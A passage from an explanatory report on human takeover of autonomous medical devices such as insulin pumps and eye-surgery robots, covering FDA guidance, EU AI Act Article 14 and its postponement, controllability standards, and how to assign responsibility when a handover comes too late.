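The guidance is non-binding, so manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law, but the law requires them to verify and validate their designs. Since February 2026, they have had to do this under new quality rules based on the international standard ISO 13485. FDA considers the new requirements substantially similar to the old ones.

The guidance does not set a minimum number of participants, a maximum response time or an acceptable failure rate. A manufacturer could test 30 nurses, see no failures and present this as proof that handover works. FDA encourages manufacturers to discuss their test plans in advance, so its reviewers can ask for more, but a hospital cannot tell from the guidance how much evidence FDA required for a particular device.

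For machine learning, FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model, its training, and how well the data represent the intended patients. The lack of more specific recommendations is a serious gap for a pump that keeps learning. In a test, nurses take over from the pump as it behaves at that time. If the pump later adapts and reaches its limits in different circumstances, the test results may no longer apply.

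### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, human oversight of high-risk AI systems is a legal duty. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
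- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override it
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Oversight is particularly for risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management, accuracy and robustness (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). A developer therefore cannot justify using a poor sensor by having a nurse on standby.

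Article 14 sets no time limit for taking over and describes no test. Awareness of over-reliance is also weak protection, since the pilots who shut down a healthy engine had just been reminded to check other indicators. A stop button needs careful design when a patient depends on a drug. For someone on norepinephrine, for example, the safe state might be a constant dose.

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. Under the original Act, all the rules would have applied by August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, to 2 August 2028. That date appears in the final text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

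AI systems already in use by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private hospital that buys an autonomous pump in 2027 might therefore use it for the pump's whole life without Article 14 applying.

The European Parliament and Council also narrowed what counts as a safety component, one of the ways AI inside a product can be classed as high-risk. The developer must intend the component to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, so AI that serves only automation or convenience does not qualify. Software that keeps blood sugar within safe limits seems to have a safety function, but the developer's description of its purpose will influence whether it qualifies.

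The rules could change again before 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 to make medical device law the main framework for AI medical devices. In September 2026, TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* warned that the human oversight duty would then no longer apply directly, and that it was unclear how far the Commission would reintroduce it. TÜV-Verband represents companies that test products, so it has an interest in the outcome. Team-NB, which represents organisations that certify medical devices, was less concerned when lawmakers considered the same move for the Omnibus, and expected the requirements to reappear in device law.

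On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's public health committee supported removing the overlap and asked the Commission to propose rules suited to AI-based devices. It also wants rules on human oversight within health institutions, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. This is a negotiating position, so the law has not changed. A manufacturer planning for 2028 would still be wise to collect evidence on takeover, because the law is likely to require some form of oversight whether or not the overlap is removed.

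### Technical standards and UK guidance

Two technical documents deal more directly with handover. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification on the controllability of AI systems, covers how people can observe a system's state, how control passes, what the transfer requires, how to handle uncertainty during it, and how to test these things. IEC 60601-4-1, a 2017 technical report, gives guidance on medical electrical equipment with a degree of autonomy. It describes that degree by how the operator and the equipment divide four tasks: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Kaber and Endsley did much the same in their experiments.

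Both are general frameworks, so a manufacturer still has to decide how quickly a nurse must respond to a particular pump. Sujan and colleagues interviewed 26 patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators, and concluded that technology developers need to be more aware of existing standards.

In July 2026 the UK regulator, the MHRA, issued guidance on software that listens to consultations, updated its guidance on digital mental health products, and published further results from AI Airlock, its programme on regulating AI devices. According to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), these documents deal mainly with which products count as medical devices and how to manage AI systems over their lifetime. UK manufacturers will therefore find little in them about how a clinician should take over.

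### Should a person be the fallback?

The FDA's recommendations and Article 14 both assume, with good reason, that a person can usually add something. A nurse can find out about an unrecorded steroid, notice that a line has come out, or learn that the patient doesn't want more treatment. A person can also explain a decision to the patient's family and answer for it.

Arguments for human control based on accountability are common but often vague. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023) reviewed 42 publications that used the phrase "meaningful human control" in connection with health. Of 168 passages, 124 gave no purpose for this control. The most common purposes in the rest were compliance with ethical or legal norms and the attribution of responsibility. These aims may be worthwhile, but they are not evidence that a human fallback makes patients safer.

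In *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, Koen Cobbaert argues that a device that has to act very fast or very precisely can be safer without immediate human control. The example is a machine-learning robot for eye surgery. The surgeon may know too little about the robot's state when intervening, and may not be able to decide well enough. Cobbaert recommends continuous oversight and periodic reviews of the robot's performance, for individual patients or for groups.

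Measured takeover times support this argument. The fastest average in Zhang and colleagues' analysis was 0.69 seconds, for drivers who only had to brake. In that time, an instrument moving at one millimetre a second would travel 0.69 millimetres, which is more than the thickness of the retina. FDA also lists the ability to deliver treatment when manual control would be too slow as a benefit of closed-loop devices. Complacency makes a timely takeover even less likely. RAPS gives the example of a driver whose car has its first accident after 100,000 kilometres.

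Reviewing performance afterwards cannot help a patient who has already been harmed, and it can be slow to detect a problem. Suppose 1% of operations normally lead to a complication, and a software update raises this to 3%. A hospital investigates whenever it sees at least four complications in 100 operations. The hospital would rarely have a false alarm, but it would miss the tripled rate about 65% of the time. If several hospitals pooled data from 500 operations and investigated at ten or more complications, they would detect the change about 93% of the time. By then, about ten more patients than normal would have had a complication.

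Reviewers could act sooner if they examined the robot's recorded movements as well as complications. Records showing that an instrument repeatedly came too close to the retina would be a warning even if every patient recovered.

The two positions are compatible for many devices, because people can control some parts of a treatment and not others. A surgeon could decide whether the robot should operate, leave it alone for a movement that takes half a second, and take over if bleeding starts afterwards. Article 14 might permit this, since it requires oversight to suit the device's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it is used. A device that nobody could interrupt at any stage would be much harder to justify under the article.

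### Evidence that would decide it

Whether to rely on handover for a given device depends on how many patients a person would save by intervening and how many they would harm by intervening wrongly. Both numbers should be compared with the results of the device's own fallback.

| Per 10,000 treatments | Eye robot | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous events that the machine cannot handle alone | 10 | 40 |
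| Events in which a person prevents the harm | 2 | 32 |
| Patients harmed by a wrong or needless intervention | 5 | 3 |
| Patients harmed with a human fallback | 13 | 11 |
| Patients harmed without one | 10 | 40 |

The robot is safer without a surgeon who can interrupt the movement, even though the surgeon sometimes helps. The pump is much safer with a nurse. If better training halved the surgeons' wrong interventions, the robot's results with and without a human fallback would be almost the same.

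A simulation could estimate these numbers by randomly assigning clinicians to a version they can override or one they can't, with the same mix of faults and uneventful sessions. It would need many uneventful sessions, because wrong interventions may be rare. Manufacturers would then have to check the results in real use, where staff are less alert.

The decision to rely on handover should depend on how quickly harm develops and whether a person can correct the problem, as well as how often the machine fails. A device that fails once in 10,000 treatments may need a human fallback if the danger develops over an hour and a nurse can easily correct it. An automatic safe stop may be better for a device that fails more often if the harm takes only half a second.

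### When the handover comes too late

In the earlier example of a fixed alarm at 5.45 mmol/L, the patient whose glucose fell faster would reach a dangerously low level even if the nurse arrived as planned and did everything right. Nothing the nurse did after the request could have kept the level above 4.0 mmol/L.

Festor and colleagues assign responsibility to the AI at this level of automation. But software cannot compensate a patient or explain itself to a disciplinary panel, so responsibility has to fall on people or organisations. It should not fall on the nurse just because they had control last.

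Hille and colleagues describe the view of the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven that meaningful control takes more than having a person in the loop and also depends on the options and information that person has. By this reasoning, the nurse in the example is responsible for care after the takeover, such as rechecking the glucose, but not for a drop in glucose that was already too far advanced to stop.

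Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require a link between the system and at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying it. This requirement doesn't settle how to choose among those people. Hille and colleagues cite work on surgical robots that divides duties among doctors, other staff, institutions, insurers, engineers and manufacturers according to their roles. For a late handover, it makes sense to look for whoever had a realistic chance to prevent the harm.

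| What the records show | Who could have prevented the harm |
|---|---|
| The pump had the data to ask sooner, but its threshold was wrong | The manufacturer |
| The request was early enough, but went to a phone that nobody was carrying | The hospital |
| The patient did not meet the conditions for automatic control | The clinician who started it |
| A nurse accepted in time, was free to go and did not | The nurse |
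| The problem developed faster than anyone could reasonably have foreseen | Possibly nobody |

More than one row can apply. For example, a nurse who ignored the request may have heard 200 needless alarms that day, in which case the hospital and the manufacturers share the responsibility. Legal responsibility may also differ from moral responsibility, because liability rules vary between countries.

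A fair investigation needs good records. FDA recommends that devices log mode changes, clinicians' interventions and anything else needed to find the cause of a failure. If devices also saved the patient's condition, its rate of change and the estimated time left when someone accepts responsibility, an investigator could work out whether any treatment would still have succeeded.
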